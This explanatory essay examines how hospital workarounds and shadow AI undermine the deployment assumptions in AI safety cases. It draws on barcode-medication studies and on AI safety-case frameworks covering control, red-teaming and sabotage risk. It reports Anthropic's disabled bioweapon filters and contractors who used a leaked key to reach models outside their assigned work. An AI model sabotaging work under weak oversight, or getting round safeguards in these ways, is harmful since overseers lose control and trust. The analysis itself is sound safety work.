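# How informal workarounds undermine deployment assumptions in AI safety cases

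## Safety cases, deployment assumptions and workarounds

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a drug's packaging and the patient's wristband before giving the drug. The wristband scan is meant to stop the drug reaching the wrong person. On some wards, staff have printed a spare copy of a patient's barcode and taped it to the medication cart. When a nurse scans the copy, the computer finds a match and records a successful bedside identity check that never took place.

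*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reported copies of patients' barcodes in a study of five American hospitals. Staff had fixed them to carts, doorjambs, clipboards and the scanner, and some nurses wore several patients' codes on a belt ring or as bangles on a sleeve. A nurse who scans one patient's copy and that patient's tablets, then walks to a different patient's bed, gets no alert, because the two codes match and the computer has no information about who is in the bed.

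People who build and buy AI systems rely on checks like this one. For instance, a company that sells software for drafting medical notes can argue that the software's mistakes do little harm because a doctor reads each note first. That argument may be sound, but it applies only to workplaces where doctors read the notes.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers call a full, written argument of this sort a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

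A safety case has four parts. The claim defines what "safe" means for the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an illustration for an advanced general-purpose model, a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The evidence can include test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The argument connects the evidence to the claim by breaking the claim into smaller ones that together imply it and explaining why the evidence is enough for each. The context is the conditions under which the case holds, including who can reach the system, by what route, with which safeguards and for how long. (Buhl and colleagues call the claim an "objective" and the context the "scope".) Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

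The conclusion of a safety case depends on the deployment context as much as on the test results. A safety case for a model that a team monitors does not show that the same model is safe without monitoring.

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Defence, aviation and car manufacturers use them too. The regulator sets a goal, and the company, which knows the machinery, argues that it has met the goal. Interest in safety cases for the most capable AI models has grown since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

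Safety cases have long had critics. The review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 warned that they can become paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that organisations adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers tend to build the safety argument around release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain it from the first design until they scrap the system. This matters a good deal for the parts of the argument that concern users, who have hardly begun to work with the system on the day of release.

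### Deployment assumptions

A deployment assumption is a claim about the users, tasks, surroundings or human checks that a safety case relies on. Tests of the model alone cannot establish it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) devote a separate step of their method for AI developers to such claims. One example is that companies allowed to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) will follow the terms of service. To support this claim, a developer needs evidence about the companies.

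Everyday uses of AI rest on more modest assumptions. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up, depend on a clinician reading every draft before filing it. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), the English health service requires staff to check and correct a scribe's output before adding it to a patient's record. The assumption also affects which law applies. Under the guidance described in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician" do not count as medical devices.

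Another everyday assumption is that staff use only the AI tools their organisation has approved. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises clinicians to check for that approval before using a scribe. A hospital that has assessed only one of the dozens of products on sale relies on clinicians to make this check.

Another common assumption is that a person will deal with whatever an automatic monitor picks up. In the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a staff member, so the safeguard depends on how closely that person attends to the flags.

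England's health service has a formal procedure for passing such assumptions from one party to another. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system writes a clinical safety case report. Under its companion, DCB0160, the hospital or other body that installs the system assesses the risks of using it in its own setting. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer's report also covers "transferred" risk controls, which the hospital has to put in place. A single line in the report can transfer the job of reading every draft to the hospital. The hospital can make this a policy, but the reading is then left to a doctor, who may be at the end of a late clinic. Both standards are under revision, and focus groups for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* said AI governance was missing and asked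 for stronger monitoring after installation.

### How barcode medication administration works

Barcode medication administration, the two-scan system described above, is a human check whose workarounds researchers have studied in detail. The equipment is usually a handheld scanner linked to a computer on a wheeled cart. Koppel and colleagues set out the prescribed procedure in seven steps:

1. The nurse scans a personal ID badge to log in.
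2. The nurse collects the drugs from the supply area.
3. The nurse compares the labels with the electronic medication record, which lists what each patient is due.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on the drug.
5. The nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. The nurse gives the drug.
7. The nurse records the dose.

These steps should confirm the five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and time. The wristband scan checks the patient, and the drug scan checks the drug, dose and time. A nurse who skips the drug scan may also miss a wrong route.

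If the codes do not match the order on file, the computer sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can then fetch the right drug, find the right patient, or override the alert by entering a reason and going ahead. The nurse can also override the system when a scan is impossible, for instance because the wristband is missing. The system logs every alert, override and dose.

The check does catch mistakes. Over one year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch alerts, or nearly four for every thousand scans of a drug or patient. If the check misses an error, little remains to catch it, because giving the drug is the last stage of the process. Errors at this stage are far more likely to reach the patient than earlier ones.

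Researchers have found the system convenient to study because the log counts overrides and hospitals write the procedure down, so an observer at the bedside can see when a nurse departs from it. The log records a reason for each override, but a scan of a taped copy produces the same entry as a proper bedside scan. A manager who reads only the log will therefore see the openly declared override as a departure and the taped copy as full compliance.

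### Workarounds, and what falls outside the term

In a 2005 paper based on observations of and interviews with staff at a major teaching hospital, Kobayashi, Fussell and Xiao defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Koppel and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes anything staff do that departs from "explicit or implicit rules, assumptions, workflow regulations, or intentions of system designers".

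The wider wording suits the taped barcode better. A copy on a cart may have started as a way of coping with one torn wristband, but it can easily become the normal way of working, and then it is neither temporary nor an exception. The wider wording also takes in assumptions that nobody wrote down, and plenty of deployment assumptions are of that kind. It has a cost, which is that almost any unexpected behaviour might qualify. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, narrow it by adding a purpose: the person is getting round a real or perceived obstacle in order to reach a goal, or to reach it more easily. (Usage in the field is loose. Of the 58 studies they reviewed, only 17 defined the term at all.)

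Together, these definitions describe a workaround as an informal practice that a user adopts to get past an obstacle in the prescribed procedure and get work done. The prescribed procedure is the way of working that the designer or organisation set out and that the risk assessment assumed.

A slip differs from a workaround in that the person did not intend it. If a nurse giving four tablets in four packets means to scan each packet but misses one, that is a slip. If the nurse scans the same packet four times to save trouble, that is a workaround, and the nurse will not notice if one of the other packets holds a different drug. Researchers do not always separate the two. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) classifies workarounds for a study of four Dutch hospitals,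 and includes the case of a nurse who, after an interruption, forgets a patient or gives a drug twice. Most people would call that a slip. This inconsistency makes counts from different studies hard to compare.

The term also excludes malicious misuse. Koppel and colleagues judged that none of the workarounds they identified were malicious, and Debono and colleagues screened out studies of intentionally malicious violations. This matters for AI because safety cases for the most capable models have so far concentrated on "bad actors", such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Defences against hostile outsiders do little to prevent workarounds by people like the nurse with the taped barcode, who has a valid login and wants the right patient to get the right drug.

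Workarounds are hardest to distinguish from authorised exceptions, which are departures from the usual steps that the organisation permits. An override with an honest reason is one example. The Dutch hospitals have others, which show how much the distinction depends on local rules. At three of the four, the written instructions allow a nurse to select a patient by hand when there is no barcode to scan. In some of the hospitals, short-stay surgical patients wear no wristbands, and staff routinely attach the bands to the medication cart. One hospital's instructions for a patient who is asleep or away are to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given and check later. By contrast, Koppel and colleagues classify recording a dose before the patient has taken it as a workaround.

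Van der Veen and colleagues compare what nurses do with their own ward's written protocol. This is probably the only workable test, but it measures whether nurses follow the protocol, not whether the protocol is safe. Even if a protocol allows nurses to scan a patient's wristband from a cart, the scan cannot confirm who is in the bed. Authorised exceptions are at least written down, so someone preparing a safety case can find them and allow for them.

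### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI systems at work without the organisation's permission. It differs from the case of a doctor who files an AI draft unread, because there the hospital chose the tool. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) classes it as a form of "shadow IT", the older practice of using software and devices that the IT department never sanctioned. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. They describe the users as authorised insiders, typically with no malicious intent. Pressure to get more done, gaps in what the official tools can do and unclear guidance often drive them. On that description, much shadow AI is a workaround on a larger scale.

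Using an unapproved tool damages the safety argument more than skipping a step with an approved one. If a doctor skips the review of an approved scribe's draft, one assumption in the hospital's safety case has failed, but if the doctor pastes the consultation into a public chatbot, the hospital has no safety case for that use at all. Nobody there has asked whether the chatbot suits the task, and the hospital's logs may not record its use. The chatbot's developer may well have a safety case for releasing the model to the public, but that argument covers a different setting. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues use the term "assurance erosion" for the general condition in which an organisation can appear compliant while lacking the records to show that its oversight works.

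Koppel and colleagues point out that a workaround may be good for the patient, bad or neither. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan may be making the right choice. But a safety case supports its conclusion only for the setting it describes, so its argument may no longer hold when people work differently from the way it assumes. A hospital that uses an ambient scribe, for example, would need to know whether the scribe is still safe enough if doctors read only half of the notes.

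## Where AI safety cases and risk assessments make claims about use

Whether an AI scribe is still safe when doctors read only half of its notes depends on the doctors' role in the safety case. If the developer showed that the drafts were accurate enough to file unread, the doctors' review is an extra precaution. If the argument relies on doctors to catch mistakes, the safety case should include that as a claim and support it with evidence. Claims of this kind are usually brief in published AI safety cases, which discuss the model at much greater length.

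### The six steps

Much of the later work on safety cases for advanced AI starts from the method that Clymer and colleagues published in March 2024. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have built templates directly on it, as Feakins and colleagues point out. The method borrows from failure modes and effects analysis, an older technique in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail and trace what follows. It has six steps:

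1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes the AI models, other software and the people who help to run it, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. The decision might be to give 1,000 beta testers access through a chat window.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes. The developer turns "no catastrophe" into a list of concrete events, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers.
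3. Justify the deployment assumptions.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, for example one AI agent and the program that monitors its outputs.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems cause one together.

Step three covers every claim in the argument that does not depend on the AI's own behaviour. After establishing who can access the system and on what terms, the developer treats that setting as fixed in the later steps and assesses what the AI might do in it.

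This step includes the claim that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so test results for the original may not hold for the customer's version. The terms can forbid dangerous changes, but the developer would need something like audits or training data records to know whether customers comply.

The fuller account of step three is one short paragraph about a different claim, that outsiders will not steal the model's weights without substantial help from an AI. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could test this by attacking the developer's security. Attacks are a good way to test security but a poor way to test whether customers follow the terms of use, because someone who breaks the terms may not think of it as a breach. Suppose the terms allow a bank to fine-tune a model on its product manuals,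 and an engineer with a deadline adds customers' emails because the manuals alone gave poor results. The bank signed in good faith and the engineer only wanted a working product, but the assumption that customers follow the terms is now false.

Developers can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If a conclusion depends on two claims, the probability that both are true is P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). Let B be the claim that the setting is as described, and A the claim that the AI behaves acceptably in that setting. If a reviewer gives A a probability of 0.99 given B, and B a probability of 0.80, the combined probability is about 0.79. Further tests of the model can raise only the first number, and even raising it to 1 would bring the combined probability only to 0.80.

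The remaining 20% is the probability that the argument does not apply, not the probability of a disaster. If the argument does not apply, the reviewer has no estimate of the risk. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the probability of catastrophe during deployment. To show that the risk is below such a ceiling, a developer with real doubts about the deployment setting would need a second argument covering what happens when people use the system in other ways.

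### What each kind of argument needs from the setting

For steps five and six, Clymer and colleagues sort the available arguments into four categories, which they call inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

An inability argument concludes that the AI could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. The developer first asks a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) to list ways users or the AI might cause the outcome. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs safer "proxy tasks", such as a set of questions about developing a biological weapon. The developer then fine-tunes the model to do these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the outcome itself.

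The argument that a model is incapable of causing harm needs fewer deployment assumptions than other safety arguments. It still depends on the red team being roughly as inventive as the people who will have the model afterwards, and on the model remaining incapable while people modify it and connect it to other software. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss the best ways of extending a model, so they want the model to fail much easier versions of the tasks as well, as a margin of safety.

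They also expect inability arguments to fail as AI systems become more capable, because an AI that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. For everyday harms, the argument hardly works even now, since any program that can write down a dose can write down the wrong one.

A control argument concludes that the AI cannot cause the outcome because of restrictions that the developer has placed around it.

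In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the AI could do serious harm but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The developer tests the AI in a wide variety of circumstances and argues that it will keep behaving this way throughout the deployment. This assumes that real use resembles the tests. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways the assumption can fail. One is "distribution shift", where the conditions of use differ from those of the tests. For instance, users may together put far more effort than the evaluators did into finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. The other is "black swans", inputs so rare that the tests never include them, although one will turn up among millions of uses.

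A workaround can produce a distribution shift without anybody attacking the system. For example, a developer might test an AI scribe on recorded consultations between one doctor and one patient. A doctor who is behind on paperwork might then use it to write up a whole ward round from a few muttered remarks. The scribe may do this well, but the tests are little evidence that it will.

Deference arguments are meant for a time when AI systems and their surroundings are too complicated for people to assess. The developer would first show that an AI adviser is honest and judges at least as well as human experts, then rely on its judgement that another system is safe. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems fell far short of this.

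Developers have since begun to use AI as a reviewer, though not yet as the final judge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft company risk report left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

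An adviser of this kind needs good information about the setting, and the records in that review were Anthropic's own. A hospital's records are less reliable evidence of what happens at the bedside. Scans of taped barcodes would mislead an AI adviser that relied on the scanner logs, just as they mislead managers.

### Templates from 2025 and 2026

Later papers describe more of the context, in different ways. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers hostile users in the most detail. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards, such as filters and account bans, keep the added risk below a threshold.

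The users of concern are "novice actors", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person works at it for more than two weeks. The argument then runs as follows:

- The developer estimates the existing risk, from how long it would take a novice to cause the harm without the assistant and how much time novices are willing to spend.
- The developer estimates how much time an assistant without safeguards would save them.
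- A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get past the safeguards.
- The developer adds this delay to the novice's task, recalculates the risk and subtracts the existing risk. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

This calculation depends on several claims about use. The harmful requests in the test must be representative of those real users would make. Red team members must be more competent on average than the novices, with comparable resources and good reason to try hard. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the product's safeguards must stay in place for as long as people can use it.

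The paper also assumes that the developer will notice a growing risk and correct it within a month. It describes the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need. The developer has to forecast the risk that far ahead, including the worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. A company that takes three months to respond therefore needs a three-month forecast and a larger margin.

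Everyone who bypasses a safeguard in this example intends to do harm. That is the right group to study if the outcome is a weapon, but it means the claim that safeguards stay in place has less support than the other claims. Whether safeguards stay in place depends on people with ordinary reasons for switching a filter off, such as the developer's own staff.

Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for the most capable models mostly assess what a model can do, in isolation from any particular workplace. Their own template, the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), treats the model as part of a larger system that includes people. The developer has to argue that this system is safe enough both within its defined operating context and outside it. A developer who followed the template and claimed that doctors will read the drafts would also have to say what happens when they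 do not.

Habli and colleagues take one of their examples from intensive care, where the standard procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug into a vein. Nurses sometimes work around this, because there is no time in an emergency or because a busy doctor tells them to go ahead and promises to write the prescription later. Safety researchers call the procedure "work-as-imagined" and the practice "work-as-done". Habli and colleagues recommend mapping the practice before automating any of it, because an AI system that refuses to proceed without an electronic prescription could prevent the nurse from treating the patient in time. They consider some departures from procedure part of how the ward keeps patients safe, and they think the safety case should describe them.

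They also treat human oversight as a risk control that can weaken. Staff may not understand how the AI reached its answer, or may work where disagreeing with it feels unsafe. On this view, the claim that "a clinician reviews the output" needs evidence about staffing and the hospital's culture as well as the interface.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the deployment setting is also less stable for AI than for older machinery. In aviation or rail, engineers validate a system against fixed requirements, and the safety argument largely holds until someone changes the design. A business that builds its product on another company's language model may be unable to keep the design fixed, because the supplier can update the model without notice. Users may therefore still be following the prescribed procedure after the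 system they learned to check has changed.

Lee and colleagues also point out that many AI tasks have no agreed right answer to mark against. Assessors often argue instead that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That comparison depends on how well the assessor knows the existing process. If staff already take short cuts, comparing the system with their written procedure sets the wrong baseline. The short cuts may have made the old process more dangerous than it looked on paper or, as in intensive care, safer.

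*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins et al., March 2026) discusses how to handle residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safety engineers have tried to eliminate a hazard and then to reduce its probability or severity. The engineers record this risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In the UK, the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a scribe, this would mean recording the risk from unread drafts and naming the person who decides to accept it.

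Feakins and colleagues also dispute earlier work suggesting that arguments about an organisation's training and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable system is more likely to need a well-run organisation around it, which seems right, at least while people still supervise the work. However, their worked example covers only two hazards: an AI that hides its real aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is better organised than the safety cases they criticise, but it contains no more about ordinary workplaces.

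### A developer's claims about use in 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has revised several times, has committed it to publishing risk reports that cover all the models it has deployed. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), deals only with catastrophic risks and concentrates on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It contains a number of claims about use:

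- **Users.** Anthropic's own staff use the model heavily. Anthropic expects the general public, major governments and large technology companies to use it to a substantial degree too, including some rival AI developers.
- **Tasks.** Inside the company, people use it for coding, for generating data and for other work in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic concedes that it knows less about what outsiders do with the model.
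- **Human review.** Some internal uses have a human operator and others do not.
- **Exemptions.** Anthropic vets by hand the users whom it exempts from the filters against chemical and biological weapons.
- **Monitoring.** The company monitors internal use and gives outside users a way to report problems.

The conclusions depend a good deal on the claims about human review. Anthropic describes two extreme cases for the risk of sabotage by an AI inside an organisation. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people were always closely involved in reviewing their work, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. An organisation can drift from the first case towards the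 second without deciding to, as its staff get used to approving work they have not read.

Anthropic can look for this drift in its own offices. The report also assesses sabotage inside other AI companies and governments, where Anthropic knows much less about how people use the model. The assumption about human review is therefore weakest for some of the workplaces where it matters most.

Anthropic had already proposed vetting exempted users in October 2024, when it set out plans for stronger safeguards fitted to the "group of expected users". If a partner's work required weaker filters, a check of the partner's trustworthiness and the project's benefits would compensate for the missing safeguard. This exchange may be justified, since researchers who study diseases need answers that a filter might block. But it replaces software that Anthropic can test with a claim about what people will do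 once they are approved.

By August 2026, Anthropic had found that one of its claims was wrong. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many had not undergone screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated threat actor. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the gap.

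Anthropic then used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the harm was probably slight. But the February report did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

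This was a configuration failure, since nobody at the company appears to have been working around anything. A second incident on the same platforms comes closer to a workaround. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Whether they meant harm or just wanted a better tool, they already belonged to the group assumed to be vetted in the safety argument.

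### Which uses the rules count

Anthropic chose which uses to assess, but the rules require makers of regulated products to consider certain uses whether or not they intended them.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it) intends for it, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of both, and Article 14 requires human oversight that addresses both. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

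Failing to read a draft falls well within this definition. The instructions tell the doctor to read every draft, but a doctor at the end of a long clinic can be expected to skip some. The legal definition applies whether or not the doctor was careless. A provider of a high-risk scribe would have to estimate the risk from unread drafts even though the manual tells doctors to read them.

As of December 2026, however, that duty is not yet enforceable. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical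 devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply. The newest bans, on systems that generate sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

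The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of medical devices to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the AI Act's similar duty does not yet apply. An AI scribe that only transcribes may not count as a medical device, though, in which case neither duty would probably apply to it.

The Act covers shadow AI less clearly. The provider of a public chatbot could easily foresee a doctor pasting a consultation into it, but a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 9 does not apply. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a hospital has changed the system's purpose when one employee does so without permission. The Act defines a "deployer" as someone who uses a system under their own authority, and the hospital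 could argue that it never authorised the use.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Under the notes to the definition, this includes use by professionals as well as lay people, and intentional as well as accidental misuse. The taped barcode therefore counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer might have called it unpredictable in 2000, but could hardly do so after Koppel and colleagues described such copies in 2008. The case for leaving out a workaround weakens as it becomes more widespread and better documented.

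The standard also ranks the possible remedies. A manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then turn to warnings and training. An instruction to read every draft belongs to the last group, so a safety case that depends mainly on it relies on the weakest kind of control the standard recognises.

Workarounds are hardest to place under IEC 62366-1, the standard for medical device usability. It separates normal use, which includes the mistakes people make while trying to use the device properly, from "abnormal use". An act or omission counts as abnormal only if it is deliberate, contrary to normal use, and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the user interface. The standard's process for assessing and reducing risk covers only normal use.

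Filing an unread draft counts as abnormal use only if the doctor does it intentionally and the manufacturer can show that no further reasonable change to the interface would help. The doctor does it knowingly, and typical examples of abnormal use include the deliberate disregard of safety information. To meet the second condition, a scribe's maker could mark the passages where the recording was unclear, or show the doses separately for confirmation. Until it has tried measures like these, or can explain why they would not work, it remains responsible for addressing unread drafts. The same reasoning applies to the nurse who scans one packet four times, if the software could reasonably tell one packet from another.

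An act that qualifies as abnormal use may still be reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971, which accepts that misuse can be deliberate. The manufacturer could then leave the act out of the usability assessment but would still have to include it in the risk assessment, so a reviewer who reads only the usability file might not learn of it.

The NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the manufacturer and the hospital each to define the intended use and identify the known and foreseeable hazards to patients in normal and fault conditions. A workaround does not fit neatly into either category. It is not a fault, because the software is working as its designers intended. The nurse is not following the procedure in the manual either, so an assessor who works only from the manual will not find the workaround under normal conditions. Spending a morning on the ward may well show the assessor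 that it is normal practice there.

This gives DCB0160, the hospital's standard, an advantage. The manufacturer writes its report for many sites and has to rely on what it knows of other hospitals, whereas the hospital can check how its own staff work. "Foreseeable" therefore covers more for the hospital, which could have discovered the practice by asking its nurses.

Under all of these rules, an assessor usually has to take routine workarounds into account. The exceptions arise when a product falls outside a rule's scope, for example because it is not a medical device, or when a manufacturer successfully argues that it could do no more.

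### Five types of deployment assumption

The table sorts the claims about use by subject. For each claim, the last column gives an invented example of an informal practice that would make it false.

| Type of assumption | Example of the claim | Source of the example | A practice that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Only people who have passed a check can use the model with weaker filters | Anthropic | A vetted researcher lends a login to a colleague who is still waiting for approval |
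| For which task | Companies with fine-tuning access keep to the terms of service | Clymer and colleagues | A team trains the model for a job that the terms exclude, because the approved tool does it badly |
| With what data | The electronic record holds a prescription before the nurse gives the drug | Habli and colleagues | A nurse acts on a spoken order, and the doctor enters it an hour later |
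| Under which human check | A clinician reads and corrects every draft before filing it | NHS guidance on ambient scribes | A doctor files the last ten drafts of the day unread |
| With what monitoring | Filters and logs cover every route to the model | The Next Web, on the gap that Anthropic found | Staff reuse an internal test setting for ordinary work because it is faster |

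## How often hospital staff depart from prescribed procedures

Anyone writing a safety case for a system that people operate needs to know how often those people will depart from the prescribed procedure. Studies of barcode medication administration have found departures in anywhere from about one dose in ten to more than nine in ten. Some of that range reflects real differences between wards, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted and how.

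### Fifteen types of workaround

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They combined five methods, because each one alone would have found only some of the workarounds:

- They watched nurses give drugs at two of the hospitals, with 62 structured observations and 31 nurses whom they shadowed.
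- They interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers.
- They sat in on staff meetings about the barcode system.
- At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers listed 202 ways in which giving a drug could go wrong, 92 of them involving the barcode system.
- They analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

They checked each candidate against hospital policy and kept only those that someone had seen, reported or documented. This left 15 types in three groups. The last column of the table shows whether the override logs helped identify each type.

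| Group | What staff do | Found in the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps omitted | Scan a drug without first reading its label against the medication list | No |
| | Treat a patient without reviewing the electronic record of current drugs (doctors) | No |
| | Give a drug without reading the instructions attached to the order | No |
| | Skip the second nurse's check of a high-risk drug, or confirm it without looking | No |
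| | Give a dose without checking for new orders | No |
| | Give a drug without scanning the patient | Yes |
| | Give a drug without scanning the drug | Yes |
| Steps out of order | Record a dose before the patient has taken it | No |
| Unauthorised steps | Scan a copy of the patient's barcode kept somewhere else | No |
| | Prepare, scan or carry several patients' drugs at once | No |
| | Scan the packaging after taking the drug out of it | No |
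| | Scan one packet several times instead of each packet once | No |
| | Take the scanner into the room and leave the cart, with its warning screen, outside | No |
| | Give part of a dose and record the whole | Yes |
| | Turn off the sound of the alarms | No |

The list is probably incomplete. Koppel and colleagues expected other hospitals to have additional types of workaround. They also point out that staff can come to regard a workaround as best practice, in which case a study like theirs will miss it.

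### Overrides at four American hospitals

The study's only frequencies come from the logs. In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals recorded 307,698 doses. For 274,550 of them (89.2%), either the system raised no alert or the nurse responded by cancelling or changing the drug. Nurses overrode the system for the other 33,148. Koppel and colleagues excluded 1,376 of these overrides because the reasons were ambiguous or concerned record-keeping. The remaining 31,772 made up 10.3% of all doses.

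Nurses overrode the patient check less often, on 6,035 (4.2%) of the 142,203 occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs.

Koppel and colleagues warn that these figures do not directly measure how common workarounds are. Some overrides are reasonable. If the pharmacy sends a 20 mg tablet for a patient who is due 10 mg, the nurse may give half of it and override the alert triggered by the whole tablet's barcode. Also, most of the types of workaround in the table can happen without an override.

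### What observers counted in the Netherlands and Norway

Counting workarounds that involve no override requires an observer at the bedside. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their drug rounds at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew the students were watching them but not exactly why, because the researchers introduced each student as a monitor of the ward's drug distribution system.

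They watched 6,021 doses and discarded 228 incomplete records. Of the remaining 5,793 doses, 3,633 involved at least one workaround, which is 62.7%.

Van der Veen and colleagues assumed that workarounds would affect 8% of doses when they calculated how many to observe, but the observed rate was nearly eight times that. They knew the field well and had already run a pilot study of medication errors at four other hospitals. A safety case that relies on an expert's estimate of how often staff will follow a procedure could easily be wrong by as much.

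In a 2018 paper on the same data, van der Veen and colleagues concluded that workarounds occurred in 66% of the 5,793 administrations. That would be about 3,823 doses with a workaround, 190 more than the 2020 paper reports. The 2018 abstract gives no count to support 66%, so 62.7% is the better figure to use.

The breakdown by type is also easy to misread, because the percentages are shares of the 3,633 doses with a workaround:

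- Procedural workarounds, such as scanning nothing at all, accounted for 1,307 (36%).
- Workarounds in scanning the patient, such as giving a drug to someone with no wristband, accounted for 1,017 (28%).
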